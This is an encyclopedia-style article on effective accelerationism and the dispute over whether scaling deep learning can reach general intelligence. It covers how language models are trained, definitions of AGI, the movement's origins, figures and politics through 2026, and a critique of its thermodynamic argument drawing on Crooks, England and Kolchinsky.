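# Effective accelerationism and the debate over whether deep learning can scale to general intelligence

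## Deep learning, general intelligence and the two questions in dispute

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that favours the fastest possible technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by markets rather than central control. It began online in 2022. Separately, AI researchers disagree about whether deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, can reach general intelligence if companies keep enlarging and refining it. This dispute affects the debate over how fast to build AI, because someone who expects machines that can do most human work within a few years will see both more to gain and more to fear from speed than someone who expects a useful tool whose progress stalls.

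### How a language model is made

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its basic part, the unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces any negative total with zero. In symbols, the output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. A single unit can do very little, but with the right weights, millions of them can turn the pixels of a photograph into the word "cat".

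A training program sets those values automatically. It starts with random weights and a set of examples with known answers. The network computes an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the right answer. Calculus then gives the direction to change each weight to make the loss slightly smaller. The program moves every weight a small step in its direction and goes on to the next batch of examples. After enough steps, the network does well on new examples that resemble the ones it trained on. Researchers disagree about how close the resemblance has to be.

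The transformer is a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017, and nearly all current language models use it or a close relative. It works on tokens, units of text about the size of a short word. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then updates each list layer by layer with information from the tokens before it, in a step called attention. For each token, attention scores every earlier token, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes in information in those proportions. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", a model has to draw on "keys" more than on "cabinet", and training adjusts the weights until attention does so. The final layer gives a probability for every token that could come next.

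A large language model (LLM) is a network of this kind trained in several stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model processes a very large body of text and predicts the next token at each position. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told the journalist Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that prediction is a broader skill than it sounds, because predicting text well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

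Developers then train the model on examples of helpful answers, and after that with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. RL is easiest to apply in verifiable domains, such as formal mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the answer. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, presents the model as the result of years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, RL and alignment (work on making a model behave as its developers intend).

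After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but what it can do also depends on the software around it. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, such as one to search the web or run code, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A model that repeats this loop for minutes or days is working as an agent. Any information it gathers during the task is stored in that text, not in the weights, and is lost when the task ends unless the software saves it.

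All of this takes compute, the calculation used to train or run a model. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), breaks the growth of the past decade into three factors. Compute per dollar has risen about 1.5 times a year and spending on hardware about 2.5 times, which together make the largest training runs roughly four times bigger each year. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplying the three gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute" and calls very uncertain. The gain from algorithms came mostly from many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer,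 so "current methods" have kept changing even in years when nobody announced a new design.

As of December 2026, models made in this way write and test large programs, operate ordinary computer software, and have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for years. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the capabilities index of the research institute Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both on tasks from the institute's daily work, and neither met the institute's standard for its own employees.

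### What counts as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is commonly defined as an AI system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses nearly this wording, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, adopts the same definition. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, but hardly anyone noticed. A few years later, a group of researchers independently adopted it at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

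By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, quoted in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), describes a common view of AGI as the point where AI matches people "at all tasks". *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes both views from a further group of definitions, which require that a system be able to learn any intellectual task a person can learn, whatever it can already do.

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for its release by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

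By the standard of economically valuable work, the evidence suggests that current models are not yet generally intelligent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would mark a colleague's. Astra scored 65% on average, level with the best rival, but someone else usually has to finish work of that standard. On freelance work, another strong model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on only 15.8% of commissioned projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Even a high score on tests like these would not settle the matter, because the tasks are better defined and more self-contained than a real job, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What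 do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. Nor do these figures measure the share of all valuable work that a model could take over, which is the quantity relevant to the definition.

If AGI has to do every task a human can do, Astra does not qualify, because there are many ordinary tasks it cannot do. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese commentary on OpenAI's claim, lists scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on one that imitates office workflows. Neither test covers physical work such as plumbing.

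The evidence on whether AI can learn any job is mixed. ARC-AGI-3 tests a system in unfamiliar environments without telling it the rules, so it has to work out the goal as it goes. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. It scored 99.9% with an adapter from OpenAI that let it keep its hidden reasoning between requests and carry forward a compressed record of what it had tried. In such settings, Astra also invented its own notation, and did so more efficiently than the median person, but Huxiu notes that it discarded the notation afterwards and started the next task without it. Learning a job requires retaining what was learned from one day to the next. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, called the result important progress in generality but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

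By some definitions, AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas holds that it arrived with the first large language models, which were clumsy but general. He treats generality as separate from skill, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI was already AGI under different definitions. The claim held when AGI was defined by performance on many cognitive tasks, but failed when it was defined by efficient learning. It remained undecided under the economic definition for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour.

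Every definition has problems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that definitions based on performance require testing on an ever-growing list of tasks, whereas a definition based on learning has a natural measure, how quickly a system adapts to something new. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* raises a problem with the learning-based definition, that a model with broad enough pretraining could appear to learn what it had in effect already seen. The wording also affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116.

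### A question of value and a question of fact

Whether AI development should go faster depends on how much weight a person gives to the possible gains and harms, and on who would bear them. The question of whether current methods are enough to reach AGI is factual, and evidence could in principle settle it once the parties agree on a definition. People can agree on one question and disagree on the other. Sarma and colleagues describe a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but reach different conclusions because they weigh security risks against innovation differently. Facts still affect the choice, since the size of the gains and harms depends on what the technology can do.

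The factual question has two parts, which the RAND report calls continuation and sufficiency. Continuation is whether more compute and data will keep making models better. Sufficiency is whether those improvements, however long they last, will produce general intelligence. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that enlarging current methods, with incremental improvements, is enough to reach general intelligence. It requires sufficiency and, if today's models fall short of general intelligence, continuation as well.

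The questions of continuation and sufficiency can be answered separately, so the RAND report simplifies a little when it sorts opinion into one camp that expects both and another that expects a plateau and insufficiency. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) accepts the measured relationship between scale and performance but denies that it leads to general intelligence, because existing benchmarks leave out much of what such intelligence needs. Agüera y Arcas holds that current methods have already proved sufficient and would remain so even if progress stopped. The RAND report also observes that both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising. Most of the current disagreement is therefore about sufficiency, and the evidence that would change opinions is performance on problems unlike anything in the training data, on reasoning about cause and effect, and on long chains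 of steps.

The insufficiency view also has a weaker and a stronger form. On the weaker view, language models cannot become AGI but can do enough research to help find the design that will, in which case their limits might delay AGI very little. On the stronger view, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a key variant, current systems also lack the creativity to invent their own successors, so people have to make the breakthrough.

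### Three meanings of "current architectures"

Much of the dispute is about whether "current architectures" are enough, but people use that phrase for three different things. It can mean the network design, such as the transformer. It can also mean the training method, including the data, the loss and the kind of reinforcement learning developers use. Or it can mean the whole system, which includes the trained model, its tools, its stored notes and the software that runs it.

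An argument that works against one of these may not work against the others. Genewein and colleagues draw a related distinction in comparing language models with AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a learning agent. They write that the fair comparison for a learning algorithm is a network design together with its training algorithm, not a trained model. If a trained model cannot do something, that shows a limit of that model, but the same transformer might manage it after different training. A similar distinction applies to Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. The 62.7% score is closer to a measure of the model, while the 99.9% score measures the model inside software built to suit it. The criticism that Astra loses track of what it has tried is accurate for the standard setup but not for the adapted one.

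The distinction matters most for systems that join a language model to a proof checker. A proof checker such as Lean is a conventional computer program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The language model writes a proof in the checker's formal language, the checker accepts it or reports where it fails, and the model revises it and tries again. This pair is a current architecture in the sense of a system, because researchers already run such pairs, and several of the proofs of 2026 exist in a form that Lean can check. It is not a current architecture in the sense of a network design, because the checker has no weights and follows rules that people wrote rather than learning from data, which makes the pair more than a transformer, however large. The checker becomes part of the recipe if a developer uses its results as the score in reinforcement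 learning, but not if the developer uses it only after training.

Both camps in the RAND report can therefore claim a language model paired with a checker as an example of their own approach. Those who think current methods are sufficient include tool use among those methods, as part of the "scaffolding" around a model. Some of those who think current methods are insufficient list better integration of symbolic reasoning with neural networks among the innovations still to come, and a program that applies logical rules to a network's output is a simple case of this. If a language model and a checker together prove a new theorem, the two sides can agree on exactly how they did it and still disagree about whether current architectures proved it.

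## How effective accelerationism began and spread

Effective accelerationism grew out of late-night conversations on Spaces, Twitter's voice-chat feature, during the Covid pandemic. A small group, many of them engineers at large technology companies, met there to talk about where civilisation was heading. They used pseudonyms, partly so that they could vent about their jobs without their employers finding out. Nadia Asparouhova's account in The New Atlantis, *Tech Strikes Back*, describes them as frustrated by their companies' lack of ambition. One member called himself Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. He worked at Google, and he later told the physicist Steve Hsu on Hsu's podcast that he chose the name so that people would connect him with Amazon instead (*Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Manifold, July 2026).

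In May 2022, Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" on Twitter, and a newsletter set out the idea under four pseudonyms: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. It is unclear who wrote the text. Jezos remembers the group writing up notes after a long call, but he and bayeslord later credited the "original post" to Swarthy, who may be one of the four under another name. Jezos has admitted that the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation.

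Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022. It is a list of short points that Jezos worked on in his last two free weeks before starting a company. It begins with an argument from thermodynamics and moves on to economics and politics. Jezos and bayeslord hold that competing firms find uses for a new technology better than any central authority can, because no authority has enough information to steer something as complicated as a civilisation. They think regulation slows progress by reducing the variety of things people try. They also want intelligence to spread beyond Earth, in machines if biological bodies cannot make the trip. The list contains few instructions beyond letting markets experiment and building the technology. Jezos has called e/acc a "meta philosophy", and Asparouhova, who is sympathetic, agrees that it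 had no agenda.

### Lineage and namesakes

The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc, and people have used it to mean very different things. The British philosopher Nick Land developed the best-known version from the 1990s onwards, at first within the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. Land sees capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society, and he anticipates the disintegration of the human species once machines become intelligent enough.

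E/acc took several ideas from Land. In a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord credit him with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they share his interest in a "technocapital singularity", the point towards which markets and machines accelerate together. E/acc also took the word "hyperstition" from Land's circle, which used it for an idea that makes itself come true. Jezos uses the word often, mostly to accuse people who fear AI of bringing about the disaster they describe.

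E/acc dropped Land's bleakness and much of his politics. Land describes a process that runs for its own sake, whereas Jezos and bayeslord expect it to produce a larger and smarter civilisation and urge people to help it along. Land's writing also helped inspire the neoreactionary movement, which wants to replace liberal democracy with something like monarchy. The founders of e/acc did not adopt that goal, although they liked the idea of "network states" that would compete for members. Still, e/acc is closer to Land than its cheerful tone suggests. Jezos and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the future they hope for does not strictly require human beings either. Land has expressed support for e/acc.

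Left accelerationists share e/acc's enthusiasm for technology but want to use it to move beyond capitalism. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who published the best-known left-accelerationist manifesto in 2013, favoured automation but also economic planning, which e/acc rejects.

Violent far-right accelerationism has almost nothing in common with e/acc except the word. White supremacists use "acceleration" for a plan to bring down society through terrorism and replace it with a racist order. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used the term this way. E/acc's founders want more economic growth and technology, both of which would end if society collapsed.

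Transhumanism, the project of improving human bodies and minds through technology, is much closer to e/acc. The founders distinguished the two in 2022, saying that transhumanists remain attached to the human form, which they compared to believing that the Sun goes round the Earth. In practice the two overlap a good deal. Jezos told Hsu that he favours genetic enhancement, expects some people to merge with machines and would upload his own mind. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of both movements, treats e/acc as an extension of a family of Silicon Valley beliefs that includes transhumanism.

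The name "effective accelerationism" plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a group whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Many effective altruists later came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and some went to work on safety at the leading AI companies.

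Jezos presents the disagreement with effective altruism (EA) as one about ethics. He says effective altruists try to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, while e/acc measures progress by the energy a civilisation captures and uses. His description fits one strand of EA, and he concedes that he does not know whether all its members think this way. In practice, the two movements disagree about caution, though e/acc's founders were milder on this than their reputation suggests. Bayeslord insisted that the movement did not oppose work on alignment, and called "reliability engineering" valuable. He objected to letting fear, or people who wanted power, decide how AI would develop.

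### From profile labels to the OpenAI crisis

E/acc has no membership list, and its supporters describe it as leaderless. People joined by adding "e/acc" to their names or profiles on Twitter, which made support hard to measure. A tag might mean that someone accepted the whole philosophy, or only that they liked technology and were tired of hearing about its dangers.

Jezos designed his posts to spread. He told Hsu that Twitter's algorithm rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, so opinion on any subject gathered at two extremes. He therefore spoke through a character who took the position furthest from the AI-safety view, even where his own opinions were more moderate. Few people read long, careful posts, whereas he could write 100 short ones in a day. Because he was e/acc's main author and exaggerated on purpose, its early slogans may overstate his views.

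The movement also benefited from having a clear opponent. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people initially signed it, including prominent AI researchers. The same month, the musician Grimes warned e/acc's founders in a Twitter discussion that they were "freaking people out" and would provoke the regulation they opposed.

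E/acc's supporters called their opponents "doomers", meaning people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, and "decels", short for decelerationists, meaning anyone they thought was holding technology back. A variant, "safetycel", refers to people who put safety first. "Decel" can cover a campaigner against economic growth, a researcher who wants a global ban on advanced AI and an official who wants companies to test their products, even though these three people agree on very little. Studio Dirt collected some of the mockery of these labels, including a Twitter user's description of them as "pronouns for tech people".

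The Irish Times (2023) reported that by September 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had put "e/acc" on their profiles. Others who embraced effective accelerationism included founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom and the science investor Jim O'Neill, who became US deputy health secretary in 2025. In October 2023 Andreessen published a manifesto that Fortune (2023) described as effective-accelerationist.

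OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he was back within five days. Andreessen posted in support of e/acc that weekend (Lichtenberg, 2023), and many commentators described the crisis as a battle between effective altruists and effective accelerationists. Molly White objected in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that most people who care about responsible AI belong to neither camp. The crisis brought e/acc to a general audience, but the movement had no known part in the firing or the reinstatement.

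Two weeks later, on 1 December, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Audio specialists at the University of Colorado Denver had compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon and found that the voices matched. Forbes said that naming him was in the public interest. Verdon had not wanted his name published, but the next day he posted a photograph of himself under his real name. Pirate Wires (2023), a publication friendly to the movement, condemned the article as doxing and accused its reporter of implying that his posts were close to white supremacy. That weekend, about eighteen months after the movement began with a half-joking post, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, referred to it at a defence conference and warned that "move fast and break things" was too dangerous an approach to AI.

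### Standing and political influence in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's victory in November 2024 pleased many of e/acc's supporters. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned e/acc in his comments on the result. The next month the libertarian magazine Reason interviewed Verdon about his proposal for a "Second Amendment for AI", a right to own the computing power that AI needs (*Guillaume Verdon*, 2024). The new administration then opposed most regulation of AI, as e/acc had wanted.

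Verdon believes that e/acc helped to cause this. He told Hsu that policy follows public opinion and that the movement had created a new pole of opinion to stop governments from over-regulating AI. "We won, right?" he said. "At least for now." This is possible, but the main evidence for it is his own word. Better evidence would be an official who credits the movement with changing a decision, or a policy whose wording came from its members, and neither has come to light. The clearest connection is through individuals such as Andreessen, who has advised Trump. However, he also has large investments in technology companies and would have had reasons to oppose regulation even if e/acc had never existed.

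According to Forlini, the administration was also motivated by fear of losing ground to China and fear that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) similarly attributes the policy to treating American technological leadership as a matter of national security. This reasoning partly conflicts with the views of Verdon, who regards a large gap in AI power between countries or companies as the greatest danger and would like governments to be the last to control the technology. In September 2026, the Defense Department promised that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT".

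Verdon nevertheless told Hsu that he was "aligned" with the administration and thought its AI policy had been good. He gave the interview in Berkeley at Manifest, a conference that draws many people who fear AI, and said he had come to debate them. He had once wanted no central control at all, but now thought some balance was necessary and that "maybe we can have some regulation", although he found none of the current proposals suitable and preferred no rules for the time being. In an informal Twitter poll in the movement's early days, its followers split about evenly between left and right, and Verdon said then that the argument over growth had replaced the old culture war. By 2026 he thought accelerationists and doomers had come to lean towards opposite political sides.

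The administration began its own campaign against effective altruism in mid-September 2026, after several AI industry leaders had called for slower development. Scribner (2026) describes the campaign in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Trump told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that the idea of an AI takeover was "a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort to make Dario Amodei, Anthropic's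 chief executive, the face of "doomerism". Amodei denies any link to effective altruism, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), although the movement has had ties to Anthropic's early staff and funders.

E/acc had been attacking the same people, often in the same words, for four years, but that does not establish that the movement caused the campaign. "Doomer" had long been in general use, and Scribner attributes the administration's hostility to rivalry with China without mentioning e/acc. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an opinion article in a London student newspaper, does credit the movement with a leading role in the debates of August and September. Its examples are Trump, Nvidia's chief executive and the attorney general, all of whom favoured speed or opposed regulation. This shows that powerful people agreed with e/acc, but not that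 they got their views from it. Mathur also names Andreessen as a co-founder, whereas Verdon lists him among the people who took up the idea after it had gone viral.

The campaign may not have helped the accelerationist cause. Forlini reports that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A single poll cannot show that the campaign caused the hostility, but it suggests that ridicule had not ended the worry.

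### Critics and defenders

White calls both EA and e/acc a "thin philosophical veneer" over the technology industry's usual pursuit of money. She finds it telling that philosophies from Silicon Valley so often justify what makes their followers richer. Andreessen, she argues, adopted e/acc when his firm had lost prestige through its bets on cryptocurrency, technology workers were organising and legislators were considering new rules, which gave him good reason to want a philosophy that treated such obstacles as immoral. White also thinks the quarrel between the two movements helps AI companies, because both sides assume that superhuman AI is close and the argument draws attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms and the loss of artists' rights.

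Her explanation fits the investors better than the movement's founders, who began as salaried engineers posting under pseudonyms, with no obvious way to profit. It partly applies to Verdon, who was founding Extropic, an AI hardware company, the same summer he wrote the principles. A financial motive is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Asparouhova defends e/acc as a corrective to pessimism. She says the technology industry was naively confident until about 2016, when the public turned against it and many engineers came to feel ashamed of their work. She thinks it strange that AI's own builders were calling for restraint before the technology had done demonstrable harm. Verdon wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes", and Asparouhova believes the industry needed one, even if e/acc could not tell anyone what to build. Business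 Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) also presented the movement as a reply to pessimism. This defence is mainly about morale, and it could be correct even if the warnings about AI are correct too. A corrective to pessimism was easier to justify in 2022, when Verdon found AI-safety thinking dominant in the Bay Area, than in September 2026, when the US government was campaigning for speed.

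Other critics think the philosophy is dangerous whatever its followers' motives. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, attacks a wider set of Silicon Valley beliefs about superhuman AI as a cult whose members now hold power and want to replace democracy with rule by the very rich. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) criticizes e/acc itself, including its slogan "accelerate or die", for presenting technological progress as inevitable and putting it above human dignity. Verdon told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress, but he also warned that doomers could create a world government that stifled it. His answer is that people can choose how much suffering happens along the way, and that some societies will fall behind while others advance. If so, he thinks progress is inevitable somewhere, but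 each society can still decide how fast to advance and what to risk.

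## The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon's belief that nobody can stop progress rests partly on physics. The points in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* are loosely connected, but the main argument runs roughly like this:

1. When an outside source of energy keeps pushing on matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more of that energy and dissipate it, which means turning it into waste heat.
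2. Life, evolution, intelligence and capitalism are all cases of this tendency.
3. The universe therefore makes futures that capture more free energy exponentially more probable.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help it along.

The first three premises are claims of fact, and the fourth is a claim about what people should do. Jezos and bayeslord credit the underlying idea, dissipative adaptation, to the physicist Jeremy England, who developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They say it derives from theorems by Chris Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. Those theorems are sound, but they are much too weak to support the argument.

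### Entropy, free energy and the Crooks relation

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer can see of a system. The molecules of a gas have far more possible arrangements when the gas fills a room than when it sits in one corner, so the spread-out gas has higher entropy. With Ω equally likely arrangements, the entropy is S = k ln Ω, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ln is the natural logarithm. If some arrangements are more likely than others, the formula becomes S = −k Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each arrangement. The second law of thermodynamics is that the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall, on average.

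Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work at a given temperature. It is given by F = E − TS, where E is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) defines the difference in free energy between two states as the work needed to get from one to the other by a reversible process, which wastes no work. Real processes take more work, and the excess ends up as heat that raises the entropy of the surroundings.

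In 1999, Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, derived an exact formula for how waste makes a process hard to reverse. One of the examples is a gas in a cylinder whose walls stay at a constant temperature. A piston compresses the gas at a steady speed, and in the reverse experiment the piston moves back out at the same speed. The molecules move differently each time, so the work varies from run to run. The Crooks relation is

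P_forward(W) / P_reverse(−W) = e^((W − ΔF)/kT)

The numerator is the probability that the compression takes an amount of work W, and the denominator is the probability that the expansion gives the same amount back. W − ΔF is the wasted work. If the waste is 10 kT, the ratio is e^10, or about 22,000. One joule of waste at room temperature is more than 10^20 kT, which is why nobody sees a broken egg reassemble itself. The relation holds however violently the piston moves, and experimenters have confirmed it in settings from RNA folding to single-electron devices, according to *Thermodynamic work in the quantum regime* (2026). Jarzynski's result follows from the relation and lets experimenters calculate a free-energy difference from many repetitions of a fast, wasteful process.

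The Crooks relation compares the probability of a process only with that of its own reverse. *Quantum Fluctuation Relations* (2017) summarizes it by saying that energy-consuming processes are exponentially more probable than energy-releasing ones, which sounds much like the claim that the universe "exponentially favors" certain futures. But knowing that an egg is far more likely to break than to unbreak isn't enough to predict whether a particular egg will break or stay in its box.

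### England's bound and the RNA replicator

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied this kind of reasoning to things that copy themselves. Call the situation with one replicator and its ingredients I, and the situation with two replicators II. Each microscopic path from I to II has a reverse path, and the heat released along the way fixes how much less likely the reverse is. Averaging over all the paths gives a general rule, with entropy measured in units of k:

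entropy produced from I to II ≥ ln [P(I→II) / P(II→I)]

The exact equation turns into an inequality here because the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. Now suppose that each replicator copies itself at a rate g and that a copy turns back into its ingredients at a rate δ. In a short time dt, the two probabilities are g·dt and δ·dt. The dt cancels, which leaves England's bound:

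entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ)

So a replicator that multiplies quickly and rarely falls apart has to produce more entropy for each copy.

England applied the bound to a self-replicating RNA molecule from a laboratory. The molecule doubled in an hour, and RNA has a half-life of about four years, or 35,000 hours. Multiplying the natural logarithm of 35,000, about 10.5, by the gas constant and the temperature (together about 0.62 kilocalories per mole near body temperature) gives a minimum heat of roughly 6.5 kilocalories per mole, which England gives as 7. Experiments suggest that the reaction releases about 10, so the molecule seems to operate fairly close to the limit. DNA lasts much longer, with a half-life of about 30 million years on England's figures, so a DNA version that doubled every hour would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction can supply.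 England found this intriguing because other scientists had already argued, on different grounds, that life began with RNA.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general rule but not this use of it. In the bound, δ has to be the rate at which copying runs exactly backwards. England's four years is the time water takes to break RNA, a different reaction with different products. The true reverse uses up pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, and can run at about a minute per nucleotide (one unit of the RNA chain) when pyrophosphate is plentiful. Under those conditions, 7 kilocalories is not a minimum. England's formula also assumes that a replicator can have fixed per-individual rates of both copying and turning back into its ingredients, which Kolchinsky proves is impossible. Most real replicators decay into something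 other than their ingredients, and then thermodynamics sets no universal relation between their copying and decay rates.

The formula may give little information about a living thing, as the bacterium *E. coli* shows. Using the rate at which the bacteria actually die, the minimum is 7.6 units of entropy per division, less than the cell produces by splitting a single molecule of its chemical fuel. England estimates that a division really produces about 330 billion units.

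### Whether more dissipation makes an outcome more likely

Even a perfect version of England's bound would not support the claim that the universe favours dissipation, because the bound is only a minimum on the heat a replicator must produce. If every transatlantic flight needs at least 30 tonnes of fuel, it does not follow that aircraft that burn 60 tonnes will become more common. A replicator can produce any amount of heat above the minimum without copying itself any faster.

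England's 2012 paper describes the low waste of *E. coli* as remarkable. It estimates, from the slow breakdown of proteins, that the bacterium releases less than three times the heat that physics requires. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) similarly examines how cellular machinery can use or avoid dissipation, because natural selection should favour machines that perform well.

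The claim about what is probable comes from a later paper, by Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. They compare two possible futures, II and III, for the same starting state while an outside force drives the system. With some simplifying assumptions, the logarithm of how much likelier II is than III comes out as

Δ(internal entropy) + Δ(ease of return) + Δ(average dissipation) − Δ(fluctuations)

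where each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III. A future is likelier if more microscopic arrangements count as an instance of it. It is also likelier if the system could easily get back from it, which sounds odd until one remembers that a low barrier between two states speeds up travel in both directions. With those things equal, the likelier future is the one that the system reaches by dissipating more energy, provided it does so reliably. Energy from outside can lift the system over a barrier, and once that energy has escaped as heat it is no longer there to carry the system back.

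The simplest example in the paper is a particle that sits between two wells and can hop left or right. An outside force makes the left well and its barrier rise and fall together, while the right side stays still. When the left barrier is low, the particle hops left more easily, and it releases heat as it lands. The paper designs the example so that the particle can return equally easily from either well. In this example, the more likely hop also releases more heat. If the barriers are normally 10 kT high, a hop to the left is up to e^5, or about 150, times as likely as a hop to the right, and it releases exactly 5 kT more heat.

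In other cases, dissipation and lasting change do not go together. A driven system can cycle through the same states, producing plenty of heat without any lasting change. In another of the paper's examples, a particle can take two routes to the same place, and the barriers on those routes fluctuate out of step. Average dissipation is zero whatever the height of the barriers, yet the particle becomes less likely to make the trip as the fluctuations grow. Perunov and colleagues write that dissipation is "sometimes, but not always" linked to lasting change, and that maximising it alone is not predicted to be a likely outcome.

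Some evidence supports dissipative adaptation as a mechanism. Perunov and colleagues mention a simulated chemical mixture whose natural frequency shifted towards that of the force driving it, and an experiment in which silver nanorods assembled under coloured light and came to match its frequency. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) found a model quantum system in which the best-adapted state was the one that had absorbed the most work. These systems are simple and have a well-defined drive, and researchers could measure or calculate the relevant quantities in each.

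England has been careful about going further. In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015), England warns that dissipation need not increase over time. Sometimes the most likely result is "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". The system absorbed a great deal of energy before reaching that state but can no longer do so. A reader quotes this passage beneath the LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*.

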